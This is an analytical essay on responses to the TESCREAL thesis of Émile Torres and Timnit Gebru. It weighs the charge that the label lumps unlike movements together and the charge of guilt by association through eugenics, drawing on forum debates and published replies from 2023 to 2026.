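# Replies to the TESCREAL critique: the charges of lumping and guilt by association

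## What the TESCREAL thesis claims and who answered it

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, (modern) cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, who used to write as a longtermist, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, known for her work on the harms of AI, coined it in 2023. They were writing a paper on why companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across all mental tasks. They needed a short name for the ideologies they saw behind that goal.

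Torres and Gebru hold that the seven TESCREAL movements share origins, members and a vision of the future, and that critics should therefore treat them as one "bundle". Effective altruists, rationalists, transhumanists and some outside scholars have disputed this since 2023.

### The seven movements

The letters follow, roughly, the order in which the movements appeared. In Gebru's and Torres's account, which the website Globaia condenses, they are these:

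- Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to re-engineer their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman", far longer-lived and more intelligent than anyone now alive. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957.
- Extropians were the first organised transhumanists, libertarians who looked forward to intelligence, order and lifespan growing without limit. Max More co-founded their Extropy Institute in 1988.
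- Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to bring on the "Singularity", a point after which technology changes too fast for people to comprehend. Ray Kurzweil, their best-known author, predicts it for 2045.
- Modern cosmists want our posthuman descendants, among them sentient AIs and minds uploaded to computers, to spread through space and remake the universe. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, published their manifesto in 2010.
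- Rationalists, in this sense, are the community around the website LessWrong, who train themselves to reason and decide better. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the site in 2009.
- Effective altruists use evidence and explicit calculation to work out how limited money and time can do the most good. The philosopher William MacAskill co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future, because most of the people who will ever live may live then. The philosopher Toby Ord made the case in the book *The Precipice*.

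Some of these descriptions are disputed. Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defines longtermism as the belief that long-run effects are one of the most important considerations in ethics. Globaia says longtermists believe that the far future matters more than nearly anything happening today. A person can hold Brennan's milder view and still put most of their effort into present problems. Much of Torres's alarm concerns the stronger view that Globaia describes.

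Torres explained the grouping to a general audience in June 2023, in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Torres wrote that extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are just variations of transhumanism, and that extropianism is mostly defunct but included because of its influence on the others. The first half of the acronym therefore describes a single family that few people would object to naming together. Adding rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism requires an argument.

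Torres also introduced the word "TESCREAList" for a person within the bundle, and defined it in two ways in the same Truthdig article. Near the start, a TESCREAList is someone who endorses most or all of the ideologies. Later, it is anyone "linked to" more than one of them. The second definition is much wider, since a person can have links to two movements while rejecting most of what the other five stand for.

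### The argument of the 2024 paper

Gebru and Torres published their full argument in April 2024 in *First Monday*, an online academic journal. They asked which ideologies drive the race to build AGI. Jaiswal (2025), summarizing the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, writes that they drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and their funders, and scholarship on the history of eugenics and transhumanism.

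Gebru and Torres divide the history of eugenics into two waves. The first eugenicists, following the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, wanted to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children, with more births among people whose traits they prized and none among people they called unfit. That wave had died down by the 1970s. The second began in the 1990s, once genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter human traits within a single generation. Individuals would choose the changes instead of having the state impose them, as it had in the first wave. Supporters of the second wave say they have nothing to do with the prejudices of the first. Gebru and Torres doubt this and cite the TESCREAL movements as an example.

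According to the paper, twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, the other movements grew out of it or around it, and people in those movements then took up AGI as a goal and funded it. The paper's main claim rests on this history. As DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, restates it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the set of values behind much of the pursuit of AGI has its roots in "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

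Gebru and Torres also claim that the old eugenicists' racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism remain widespread among people working towards AGI, and that these people therefore build systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power. As evidence, Jaiswal reports, they quote offensive statements by prominent figures, point to support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence, and describe a general preoccupation with IQ. One of their more concrete examples is a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested on people. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, said that a candidate with an IQ of 100 would have lost points under it. Such an episode is good evidence about the people who designed the system, but finding out how widespread these attitudes are across seven movements would require surveys rather than a collection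 of quotations.

Gebru and Torres also argue that a company that presents AGI as a danger to be managed can call itself an "AI safety" organisation protecting humanity's future. They say the same company keeps releasing unsafe products and escapes responsibility for the harm those products do now.

Their recommendation rests on a point about engineering. According to the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces in part, engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard methods because they know what it is for. But nobody can properly test an undefined system that is supposed to do anything, because nobody can list what it should and should not do. The paper therefore recommends that researchers stop trying to build AGI and make "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. People arguing over the label have mostly not addressed this argument,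 which doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. A reader could accept that history and still believe that engineers can make general systems safe enough to use.

The paper qualifies its claim about cause. Gebru and Torres grant that many people who work on AGI do not subscribe to the ideologies and may not know how close they are to them. In the Truthdig article, Torres also granted that Microsoft and Google want profits, and called the ideologies the other, "no less integral" part of the picture. *TESCREAL*, a later reference-work entry by Torres, makes a stronger claim, presenting the ideologies as the "root causes" of the AGI race. It also adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as a forebear of the ideologies, so eugenics is no longer the only one.

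### Four reasons for one label

In a social-media thread in March 2023, Torres had already given four reasons for treating the seven ideologies as a bundle. The later writings add detail to them.

1. Descent from eugenics. Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and Torres classes transhumanism itself as "liberal eugenics", the view that parents may choose their children's genetic traits without state coercion.
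2. Overlapping communities. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were both active Extropians in the 1990s. Yudkowsky went on to found LessWrong, and Bostrom helped to found longtermism. Torres compares the movements to suburbs that have sprawled into one another until the borders between them have disappeared.
3. A shared utopian vision. Members look forward to abundance, immortality and a posthuman civilisation of trillions spread among the stars, and see superintelligent AI as the most direct way there.
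4. Influence on AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also co-founded two institutes for the study of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanently ruined future), invested early in DeepMind. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whom Torres counts as TESCREALists, helped to start OpenAI.

The paper's own list, as Jaiswal summarizes it, is slightly different. It combines ancestry and overlapping membership into one item and makes discriminatory attitudes a separate one. The shared vision now includes apocalypse as well as utopia, because the same people expect AGI to solve every problem if it has the right values and to end in doom if it doesn't. The revised list puts more weight on what living people believe and do, which is easier to check than a line of descent. Both lists also include influence on AI, which explains why these movements matter but is an odd reason for grouping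 them, since seven separate movements could each have influenced AI.

### The exchange from 2023 to 2026

The term spread quickly after the March thread. By mid-June 2023 the *Financial Times*, *Business Insider* and *VentureBeat* had all used or looked into it, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while as a badge of honour. The first substantial reply appeared on 12 June, three days before the Truthdig article and ten months before the paper. In it, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank of left-leaning transhumanists, called the thesis a conspiracy theory. Gebru and Torres explained the term together on 28 July at a live Truthdig event, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023).

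Not everyone who answered disputed the grouping. In January 2024, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defended the billionaires critics had been calling TESCREALists. He argued that they had done a great deal to advance society.

The paper followed in *First Monday* in April 2024. In June Brennan's essay appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, and around the same time Torres answered common objections in an FAQ. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), an academic study of the assumptions people make about AGI, lists the *First Monday* paper among sceptical accounts that risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. In 2026 Torres published new defences of the thesis. That May the philosopher Seth Lazar called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and said it left out many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied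 that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

Effective altruists were slow to reply in print, and some of them thought this was a mistake. In the autumn of 2023, members of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, argued over whether to answer hostile critics. One member blamed a policy of silence for Torres's large media presence and left-leaning academics' harsher tone towards effective altruism. Another doubted that any response would have prevented this, and thought "ignore it" was a sound rule when conflict drives clicks. A third wanted calm, boring, factual replies. This member wrote that nobody expected to convert Torres, but that readers who come across the criticism should be able to find the other side, and that people often take silence for contempt.

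One member thought more rebuttals would change little, because the hostility came from researchers who study the present harms of AI and believed that people worried about extinction were ignoring them. In this member's view, those researchers were partly right, since hardly anyone on the extinction side had spoken up for Gebru when she lost her post at Google. The member proposed solidarity and joint work on present harms. Others asked what that would mean in practice, and disagreed about whether money spent on it would do more good than money spent on mosquito nets or on preventing catastrophe. They also disagreed about whether a holiday fundraiser that Torres had run with an effective altruist, for a charity that gives cash to poor people, had improved relations or had merely made Torres seem more respectable.

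All of this was about tactics, and a movement can handle its critics badly and still be right about the substance. Some replies attack Torres's and Gebru's conduct, but that also has no bearing on whether their thesis is true.

The replies that do engage with the thesis raise three objections. The first is the lumping charge, that the label treats people with different and even opposed beliefs as holders of one ideology. The second is that Torres and Gebru condemn present views because of their origins, which is the genetic fallacy, and because of whom their holders associate with, which is guilt by association. The third is that it makes no sense to count people who believe advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity, and who work to prevent that, among the forces driving the race to build AGI. Some of them want the development of advanced AI halted altogether.

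## Does the label lump unlike groups together?

Brennan makes the most careful version of the lumping charge, and starts by conceding a good deal to Torres and Gebru. They count both Yudkowsky and Andreessen as TESCREALists, though the two seem to agree on very little. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he thinks nobody yet knows how to build an AGI that won't wipe out humanity. Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. But Brennan grants that their quarrel is possible only because both believe that there is nothing unique about human minds, that the future is about to get very strange, that AI is among the technologies that will do most to shape it, and that intelligences descended from us can and should spread across the stars.

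Brennan compares the TESCREAL groups to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant who heard about American politics would notice that both parties take liberal democracy for granted, including choosing leaders by vote and applying the same laws to everyone. People in Silicon Valley also share a worldview, which they seldom state and often don't notice because they mostly talk to one another. Brennan thinks the TESCREAL concept helps outsiders who come across Yudkowsky's or Andreessen's writing without having heard of transhumanism.

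The objection is that Torres infers that everyone in a conversation believes the premises behind it. An effective altruist can accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI while rejecting transhumanism and extropianism, and Brennan says this is not uncommon. Many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven movements.

Effective altruists and rationalists use the phrase "getting off the crazy train" for accepting some of these beliefs but not others. It means following a line of argument up to some point and refusing to go further. Brennan describes people who worry about AI but deny that a large population of worse-off people could be better than a small, happy one, and others who work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. Brennan admits that hardly anyone can defend on principle where they stop, but the lumping charge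 depends only on people stopping at different places.

Brennan has since distinguished Andreessen more sharply from the rest. In May 2026, in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Brennan said that Andreessen expects AI to transform the world as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates expect it to be able to kill everyone or make everyone immortal. If so, the two sides don't share the premise Brennan attributed to both in 2024, that the future is about to get very strange. Brennan also conceded that rationalists and effective altruists dislike Andreessen partly because his views are so similar to theirs.

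### A reply to each reason for bundling

The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog concedes much less. *Against TESCREALISM* replies to the four reasons Torres gave in the March 2023 thread: descent from eugenics, overlapping communities, a shared utopian vision and influence on AI.

The blogger traces effective altruism's origins to MacAskill, Ord and the philosopher Peter Singer, says that none of them is a eugenicist, and argues that Torres mistakes contact between movements for descent. Torres answers in a later essay, *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, also posted on LessWrong, that before effective altruism existed, Ord had written an article with Bostrom defending transhumanism and taken a job at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The link between one founder and transhumanism is therefore real, but we can infer little from it about someone who read Singer and began giving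 to charity.

The blogger says that two movements shouldn't be criticised as one just because they often mix. The blogger also rejects influence on AI as a reason, since Democratic politics has influenced AI too and nobody includes it in the TESCREAL bundle.

The reply about utopia is the strongest because it includes a counterexample. Many effective altruists simply want to help people and animals. Brian Tomasik, a writer well known in the movement, mainly wants to prevent extreme suffering. He opposes creating digital minds and colonising space, both of which Torres had listed among the TESCREAL movements' goals. His views contradict the list if it is meant to describe what every member believes.

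The general complaint behind these objections is that anyone can discredit anything by choosing what to group it with. The blogger says some opponents of democracy have invented an ideology called "Demotism", meaning rule in the name of the people, and put democracy in it alongside fascism and communism. The comparison is unfair to Torres and Gebru in one respect, because their grouping is not arbitrary: people in these movements did work together. Goertzel worked at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and Bostrom's institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

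The comparison fits better when a writer attributes one movement's fault to the others. Dave Troy did this in *The Washington Spectator* in 2023, linking cosmism to Russian nationalism and then describing the TESCREAL ideologies as aligned with Vladimir Putin's agenda. In reply, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reported knowing no effective altruist, rationalist or transhumanist who supports Putin. Torres and Gebru didn't write Troy's article, and the C in their acronym stands for modern cosmism. Still, a reader who knows the seven movements only as a group can't easily spot the mistake.

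Troy also presented the bundle as the ideology behind a rightward turn in Silicon Valley. Bentham's Bulldog replies that 72% of effective altruists are on the left or centre-left. Torres describes the core of the bundle as a libertarian version of transhumanism, so the figure suggests that most effective altruists don't share the politics of that core, though it doesn't measure their views on posthumans.

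Other people don't recognise themselves in the label. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said on a podcast in December 2024, "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them." A member of the Effective Altruism Forum from the Washington area wrote that the description did not match how the effective altruists they knew think or behave. The member admitted having little contact with people in AI safety or the movement's San Francisco wing, the groups Torres mostly writes about.

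In response to remarks like Habryka's, Torres reasonably argues that a person can hold cosmist beliefs without using the word, just as people who believe the earth is round don't call themselves round-Earthers. Torres also considers modern cosmism nearly identical to longtermism, except that longtermism has a more explicit ethical theory. Habryka may therefore know many people who think as Goertzel does. But if the label depends on what people believe rather than what they call themselves, somebody has to check their beliefs, and knowing which community they belong to is a poor substitute.

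### Torres's answers

In the FAQ of June 2024, Torres rejected the claim that critics attack, that everyone who identifies with one or more of the letters is a TESCREAList, and denied ever having made it. According to Torres, effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare are not TESCREALists. One forum member who had followed Torres's work for a while took this as an effort to stop misusing the label. The member also thought Brennan had described Torres's earlier usage accurately, but had not looked for quotations to prove it.

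Some of Torres's earlier writing supports Brennan. In Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*, Torres recalled publishing a long critique of longtermism and wrote that "TESCREALism" was now a better word than "longtermism" because it captured more of the overlapping ideas behind the general outlook. Torres was therefore using a label made from the names of seven movements for arguments developed against one.

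Torres more readily accepted the variety within the movements when talking to a sympathetic interviewer, the writer R.U. Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (2023). Sirius, who edited the transhumanist magazine *h+* from 2007 to 2010, recalled that many people in the official transhumanist organisation then thought of themselves as ordinary liberals and talked mostly about life extension and other enhancements. Sirius didn't remember much talk of sacrificing living people to future ones. Torres agreed that transhumanists vary, and mentioned the democratic socialist James Hughes, co-author of the first substantial reply to the thesis. Torres said the term was meant for the utopian hopes about technology that several of the movements had produced, especially "the worst aspects" of those hopes, which had become the most influential.

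It is legitimate to want a word for the worst and most influential part of several movements, but that word can't also describe the movements as a whole.

In the later essay, Torres argues that the differences, though real, are small. The essay opens with an imaginary Silicon Valley party whose seventeen guests are thinly disguised real people, including Bostrom, Altman, Musk and Ord. They argue all night, but the next day you realise that they all want artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, expect it soon, and hope that conscious posthumans will fill the universe. Torres calls their disagreements "relatively small variations" on one vision.

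Some of the differences between the guests do not look small. One guest would let anyone who prefers to remain human live in peace, while another would not oppose a superintelligence that had to slaughter everyone to succeed. Torres also chose the guests, and included no one who spends their time on malaria nets.

Next Torres asks the reader to picture a map of ideologies on a wall, six feet by four. Up close, the seven movements occupy different places, with considerable overlap, but from across the room they appear to sit in almost exactly the same spot. Torres's and Gebru's own views are more than five feet away.

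Like Brennan's peasant, the person across the room sees a real similarity. The peasant would be mistaken only in concluding that Democrats support the Republican platform. How similar two views look also depends on what we compare. Torres compares hopes for the far future, and many of the leading figures do have similar ones. If we instead compared what people want to do with their money this year, a donor to malaria charities would have little in common with the founder of an AI company and much in common with Torres, who has raised money with an effective altruist for a charity that gives cash to poor people.

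Torres attributes the protests to the "narcissism of small differences", the tendency of people with much in common to fight over the little that divides them. Brennan's remark about Lutherans suggests this may be partly right. But the phrase can explain a quarrel only after someone has shown that the differences are small. It is too convenient as an answer to critics, because it turns every protest into further evidence of similarity.

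Torres does give one argument for the similarity. Rationalists want to improve the world, above all by solving the value-alignment problem of how to build an ASI that shares our values. Longtermism is the biggest cause among effective altruists, and solving the same problem is one of the best ways to make the far future go well. Torres concludes that the two movements have nearly the same project. This describes the effective altruists and rationalists who work on AI well, but Torres treats them as representative of both movements, even though Torres says in the same passage that not every effective altruist is a longtermist.

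### Who counts as a TESCREAList

Torres uses the acronym to answer two questions. The first is which ideologies we must mention to explain how the race to build ASI began and why it continues. The second is which ideologies endorse a "posthuman eschatology", which Torres defines as the belief that we ought to create one or more posthuman species, either by transforming ourselves or by building successors. Torres now treats this belief as a necessary condition for being a TESCREAList, and notes that Gebru may see it differently.

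The new condition is much narrower than some earlier wordings. Two hypothetical effective altruists illustrate the difference. One works only on malaria, and the other is active on LessWrong and worries about AI but rejects transhumanism and doesn't want to create posthumans.

| Who is a TESCREAList | Works only on malaria | Worries about AI, rejects transhumanism |
|---|---|---|
| Truthdig article, 2023, near the start: someone who endorses most or all of the seven | No | No |
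| The same article, later: anyone "linked to" more than one | No | Yes |
| *First Monday* paper, 2024: someone who subscribes to, or appears to endorse, any or all | Yes | Yes |
| FAQ, 2024: not everyone who identifies with one or more letters | No | Unclear |
| *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*: only someone who believes we ought to create posthumans | No | No |

The narrower thesis avoids the best counterexamples. Tomasik no longer counts against it, and neither does the forum member from Washington or the effective altruist who fears AI without wanting posthumans. If Torres and Gebru had used this condition consistently from the start, Brennan would have had much less to criticize.

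But under the new condition, nobody can be a TESCREAList without wanting posthumans. This affects Torres's claim that all TESCREALists share "more or less the exact same vision of the future", because the central part of that vision is now shared by definition and is no longer a discovery about seven movements. The condition could also exclude some transhumanists, since someone can think adults should be free to lengthen their lives or sharpen their memories without believing that anyone *ought* to create a new species.

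Torres says the main reason for including effective altruism is that we can't understand longtermism without it. That may be good history, but a movement's role in the history doesn't show that its members fit the label. A history of the Reformation must discuss the Catholic Church, and this doesn't make Catholics Protestant. Torres chose the movements in the acronym for their role in the history, but now decides whom the label covers by what they believe about posthumans. As a result, the acronym includes effective altruism even though Torres no longer counts many effective altruists.

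### "So why not call them posthumanists?"

A LessWrong reader commented under the essay that "posthumanist" is already a word whose meaning people can guess, whereas nobody knows what a TESCREAL is until someone explains it. Torres answered that academics use "posthumanism" for something quite different, and that people have described Torres as a "critical posthumanist". Torres accepted that the acronym is strange and needs explaining.

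Readers were not satisfied. One suggested a two-word phrase such as "technological posthumanism", and another pointed out that "transhumanism" already fits and has no second meaning. This is hard for Torres to answer, because under the narrower condition a TESCREAList is very nearly a committed transhumanist who hopes to achieve transhumanist goals through ASI. On Torres's account, the acronym adds a reminder of where the belief came from. That could help a historian, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what a particular person thinks.

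The reader who proposed "transhumanism" also suspected that the word was avoided because it is harder to attach accusations to an existing word. Torres had admitted that calling TESCREAL a term of abuse "isn't entirely inaccurate", since Torres and Gebru introduced it for people they consider dangerous and deeply problematic, for instance racist or sexist. The reader thought this admission made the complaint entirely accurate, and added that Torres had given plenty of sources for the posthuman dreams but none for the racism.

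Torres does not argue for the accusations in this essay, though the 2024 paper offers evidence for them. A hostile word can also be accurate. But it is a problem when the same label is used both to describe people and to accuse them. A person who says "yes, I would like to see posthumans" meets the narrower condition, and has then accepted a name that its inventors meant as an accusation of something else.

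### How many people hold the whole set of beliefs?

Torres writes, without citing a survey, that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and that transhumanism is the water they swim in. A LessWrong commenter thought this must be badly wrong and, while acknowledging it was a guess, estimated that 5 to 10% of adults there and fewer than 20% of technology company employees are transhumanists in Torres's sense. Torres had been more cautious in the 2023 interview. When Sirius doubted that most owners and programmers would embrace the entire bundle, Torres agreed, and called the line about water a "strong suspicion".

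Torres reasons in steps from transhumanism to the rest of the bundle. A transhumanist in Silicon Valley probably believes in the Singularity. Someone who believes in the Singularity probably accepts the cosmist and longtermist picture of digital posthumans colonising the universe, and anyone who accepts that picture probably thinks we should bring it about by building ASI.

Each "probably" may be right and the conclusion may still fail for a lot of people. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that each step holds for 80% of the people who have come that far. Of 100 transhumanists, 80 believe in the Singularity. Of those, 64 accept the picture of the future, and about 51 want to reach it through ASI:

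0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

So about half of the transhumanists hold the whole set, even though each step is true of a large majority. For 95% to hold it, each step would have to be true of about 98%. The share of the whole Valley also depends on how many people there are transhumanists. If 90% were, about 46% of the Valley would hold the whole set, and if 20% were, about 10% would. As in the crazy train metaphor, each added step would lower the share further unless everyone who had come that far accepted it.

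Torres could answer that the number of believers is irrelevant. A few founders and funders can start a race to build AGI without the agreement of their staff, and Gebru and Torres granted in their paper that many people who work on AGI do not subscribe to the ideologies. The guests at the imaginary party include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If these people want posthumans enough for it to affect what they build, that matters however few others agree. But this is a claim about named individuals, so the evidence for it would be what each of them has said and done, not what other effective altruists or rationalists believe.

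## Does descent from eugenics, or bad company, discredit present views?

Torres and Gebru trace the seven movements back to eugenics. A historian may trace a view's ancestry to explain how the view arose. A critic may do so to show that a harmful attitude has survived among the people who hold the view now, or to discredit the view itself.

A critic who tries to discredit a view solely by its origins commits the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression. Researchers who look for racial bias in AI systems use these methods today, and Galton's eugenics does not make their results less reliable.

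Explaining how a view arose doesn't make this mistake, because it leaves open whether the view is right. A critic can also legitimately argue that an attitude has survived, but that is a claim about living people, and a movement's origins are only a reason to investigate it. The critic would have to show what members say and fund now, how they respond when one of them says something racist, and ideally whether such attitudes are more common among them than among other academics or programmers.

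A belief's origins matter more when nothing else supports it. If people valued the far future only because Julian Huxley told them to, his motives would be a good reason for them to think again. But longtermists argue that future people matter, that there may be a great many of them, and that we can affect their lives. A critic has to find a fault in that argument, whether or not any transhumanist was ever a eugenicist.

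### "Eugenics on steroids"

It is well documented that Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, also led the British Eugenics Society. His influence on modern transhumanists is less certain. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres traces transhumanism to the early twentieth century and dates its modern form to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the Extropians organised. That was about thirty years after Huxley popularised the word. The Extropians shared his term and his hope of improving on human nature, which makes influence plausible but doesn't prove it. Huxley also wrote against Nazi race theory in the 1930s, so even a transhumanist who took ideas directly from him need not have adopted racism.

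In the same interview Torres calls early transhumanism "basically eugenics on steroids", because its supporters wanted to transcend the human species instead of merely perfecting it. Torres had already applied the phrase to longtermism in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (2023), adding that Gebru had not gone far enough in calling longtermism "eugenics under a different name". Torres's explanation fits transhumanists, who do want to change human nature, better than it fits longtermists, since someone can try to prevent nuclear war for the sake of future generations without proposing to alter anybody.

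The phrase also blurs the difference between aims and methods. People condemn the old eugenics largely because governments sterilised and killed people in its name, and because its supporters ranked races. Transhumanists' aim is more ambitious than Galton's, but it doesn't follow that they would use force.

Some critics reply that coercion was never the only thing wrong with eugenics. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* (2023) argues that transhumanists want to engineer disability out of existence, and so have the same aim as the Nazis while using gentler means. The comparison is inflammatory, but if it is wrong to aim at a world without disabled people, it is wrong even when every parent chooses freely, and whether or not transhumanism descends from eugenics. Transhumanists can answer that wanting to cure a condition doesn't imply contempt for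 the people who have it. Brennan, arguing against Torres's calls to halt technological innovation, adds that many disabled people depend on technology to stay alive. The history of eugenics doesn't settle this moral disagreement.

History can also serve as a warning. In *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, a dialogue by Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read among rationalists, one character points out that Galton recommended voluntary eugenics but his followers made it coercive. She is therefore wary of anyone who recommends voluntary eugenics now. She is predicting what will happen from what happened last time, which is not the genetic fallacy.

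Rationalists have argued about this warning among themselves. *[Request]: Use “Epilogenics” instead of “Eugenics” in most circumstances* proposes a new word for genetic selection without coercion. A commenter objected that the lines between enabling such choices, recommending them and enforcing them had historically been fluid, and asked how parents would keep the freedom to refuse in practice. The commenter also noted that the proposal's author had not ruled out someone's suggestion that embryo selection should be a moral duty for those who can afford it. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, another LessWrong essay, studies the old movement's abuses to work out what principles should govern the new technologies. The warning raises a specific problem for defenders of these technologies to answer, unlike the bare charge that their views descend from eugenics.

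Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, stretches the word "eugenics" further, to cover replacing humans with digital minds. The article begins with an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. A powerful man's uncertainty on that question is alarming whether or not it has anything to do with eugenics.

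The word "eugenics" is less fair in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025), where Torres accuses Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind concern about AI safety. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Their hopes for posthumans may matter to someone deciding whether to support their long-term plans, but don't affect whether that argument is correct.

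### Evidence about living people

Torres and Gebru do have evidence from the present or the recent past. The best known is a 1996 email to the Extropians' mailing list, in which Nick Bostrom wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. In January 2023 he published the email with an apology, in which he repudiated it but left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences between groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words. Oxford University, where he worked, investigated and, by Bostrom's account, concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

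The email is strong evidence about Bostrom in 1996, and some evidence about the mailing list where he thought he could post it. His apology is evidence about him in 2023, though readers disagreed about what it showed. The episode is mixed evidence about effective altruists in general, because a founder of longtermism wrote the email and effective altruism's central organisation condemned it.

In 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Diana Fleischman posted a defence of eugenics, *Most people endorse some form of eugenics*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly in response to the accusations against Bostrom. It opens with a German couple who were brother and sister. The state would not allow them to marry, and the man went to prison for the relationship. Fleischman argues that anyone who supports laws against incest because of the risk to children already accepts a kind of eugenics. The post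 received many upvotes.

A year later, *Author of much discussed forum piece defending eugenics* drew members' attention to an investigation by a British anti-fascist organisation, which had reported that Fleischman hosted the podcast of *Aporia* part-time. The forum post describes *Aporia* as a magazine run by far-right activists who promote ideas about race. Fleischman's role there shows that at least one person close to the far right got a hearing in the movement. It doesn't show that the people who upvoted the argument about incest sympathised with the magazine, and treating it as a refutation of that argument would be guilt by association.

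Some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears. A forum member who thought the eugenics charge had some basis said that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* has a whole chapter on selective breeding. Others pointed out that the chapter covers five routes to superintelligence, including AI and brain–computer interfaces. Only one section concerns biological enhancement, and it has a single paragraph on selective breeding, which Bostrom sets aside as slow and as facing major political and moral hurdles. He was also discussing how superintelligence might come about, not recommending it. Another member mentioned that Bostrom had once listed "dysgenic" trends, meaning less intelligent people having more children, among possible risks to humanity's future, but acknowledged that he hadn't thought the risk very important.

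The evidence of an interest in race science is more troubling. The philosopher David Thorstad has written a series on how writers connected with these movements have engaged with "human biodiversity", a current name for race science, and one part covers Scott Alexander's blogs. In the forum discussion of that part, *Human Biodiversity (Part 4: Astral Codex Ten)*, a member considered several explanations for why some rationalists hold such views. Some may have arrived honestly at beliefs that are wrong and harmful. The member thought others were simply bigots who enjoy hearing bad things about women and Black people. The member guessed that such people were much rarer among effective altruists who aren't rationalists, and recalled that Yudkowsky had strongly condemned the far-right wing of rationalism. This criticism is more persuasive coming from a member than it would be from an opponent,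 but the member could only guess at the numbers.

Genetic selection also has financial backers. Mother Jones (2026) connects prominent AI investors with efforts to optimise children's genes, and reports on the Berkeley Genomics Project, which Benson-Tilsen founded in late 2024 to argue for editing human embryos. Every developed country prohibits or heavily restricts such editing. These projects show that liberal eugenics, the kind without state coercion, has active and wealthy supporters, but not that those supporters are racists.

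One forum member thought it much harder for a movement to exclude eugenicists than to exclude racists, because mild versions of liberal eugenics are common among analytic philosophers. Julian Savulescu, one of its best-known defenders, held a chair in practical ethics at Oxford. If liberal eugenics is as common as the member says, holding that view doesn't distinguish the seven movements from the philosophy profession, though the view could still be wrong.

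Fleischman and Torres both use the word "eugenics" very broadly. Fleischman points to practices most people accept, such as laws against incest, and concludes that eugenics can be acceptable. Torres points to the horrors of the old eugenics and concludes that enhancement is suspect. Neither conclusion follows. If the word covers both incest laws and forced sterilisation, calling something eugenics doesn't show what is wrong with it.

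Another forum member tried to restate the charge against longtermists without relying on ancestry or genetics. The member argued that some longtermists would move money from saving the lives of poor people, most of whom are not white, to supporting well-off people who might work on the far future, most of whom are white. Longtermists could therefore benefit some ethnic groups at the expense of others without intending to. The member withdrew the comment after others suggested that Torres had meant transhumanism. The restated argument was better than the one it was supposed to explain, because anyone could test it against the movement's budgets.

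### Is the thesis a conspiracy theory?

In the first substantial reply to the thesis, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh called it a conspiracy theory. They accused Torres and Gebru of combining incompatible philosophies into one toxic bundle and attributing it to a network of Silicon Valley elites, and held that this way of analysing the world is always misleading. *Against TESCREALISM* makes the same complaint more lightheartedly, picturing futurists in secret bars plotting to create astronomical numbers of digital minds.

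A forum member thought Hughes and Sennesh were using the word "conspiracy" in bad faith. The member wrote that the overlaps are obvious, that nearly all the labels fit both Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and that putting people in an unflattering category is ordinary political argument. The member was right about this, because a conspiracy theory has to allege a secret plan, and Torres and Gebru rely mainly on books, interviews and donations that anyone can look up.

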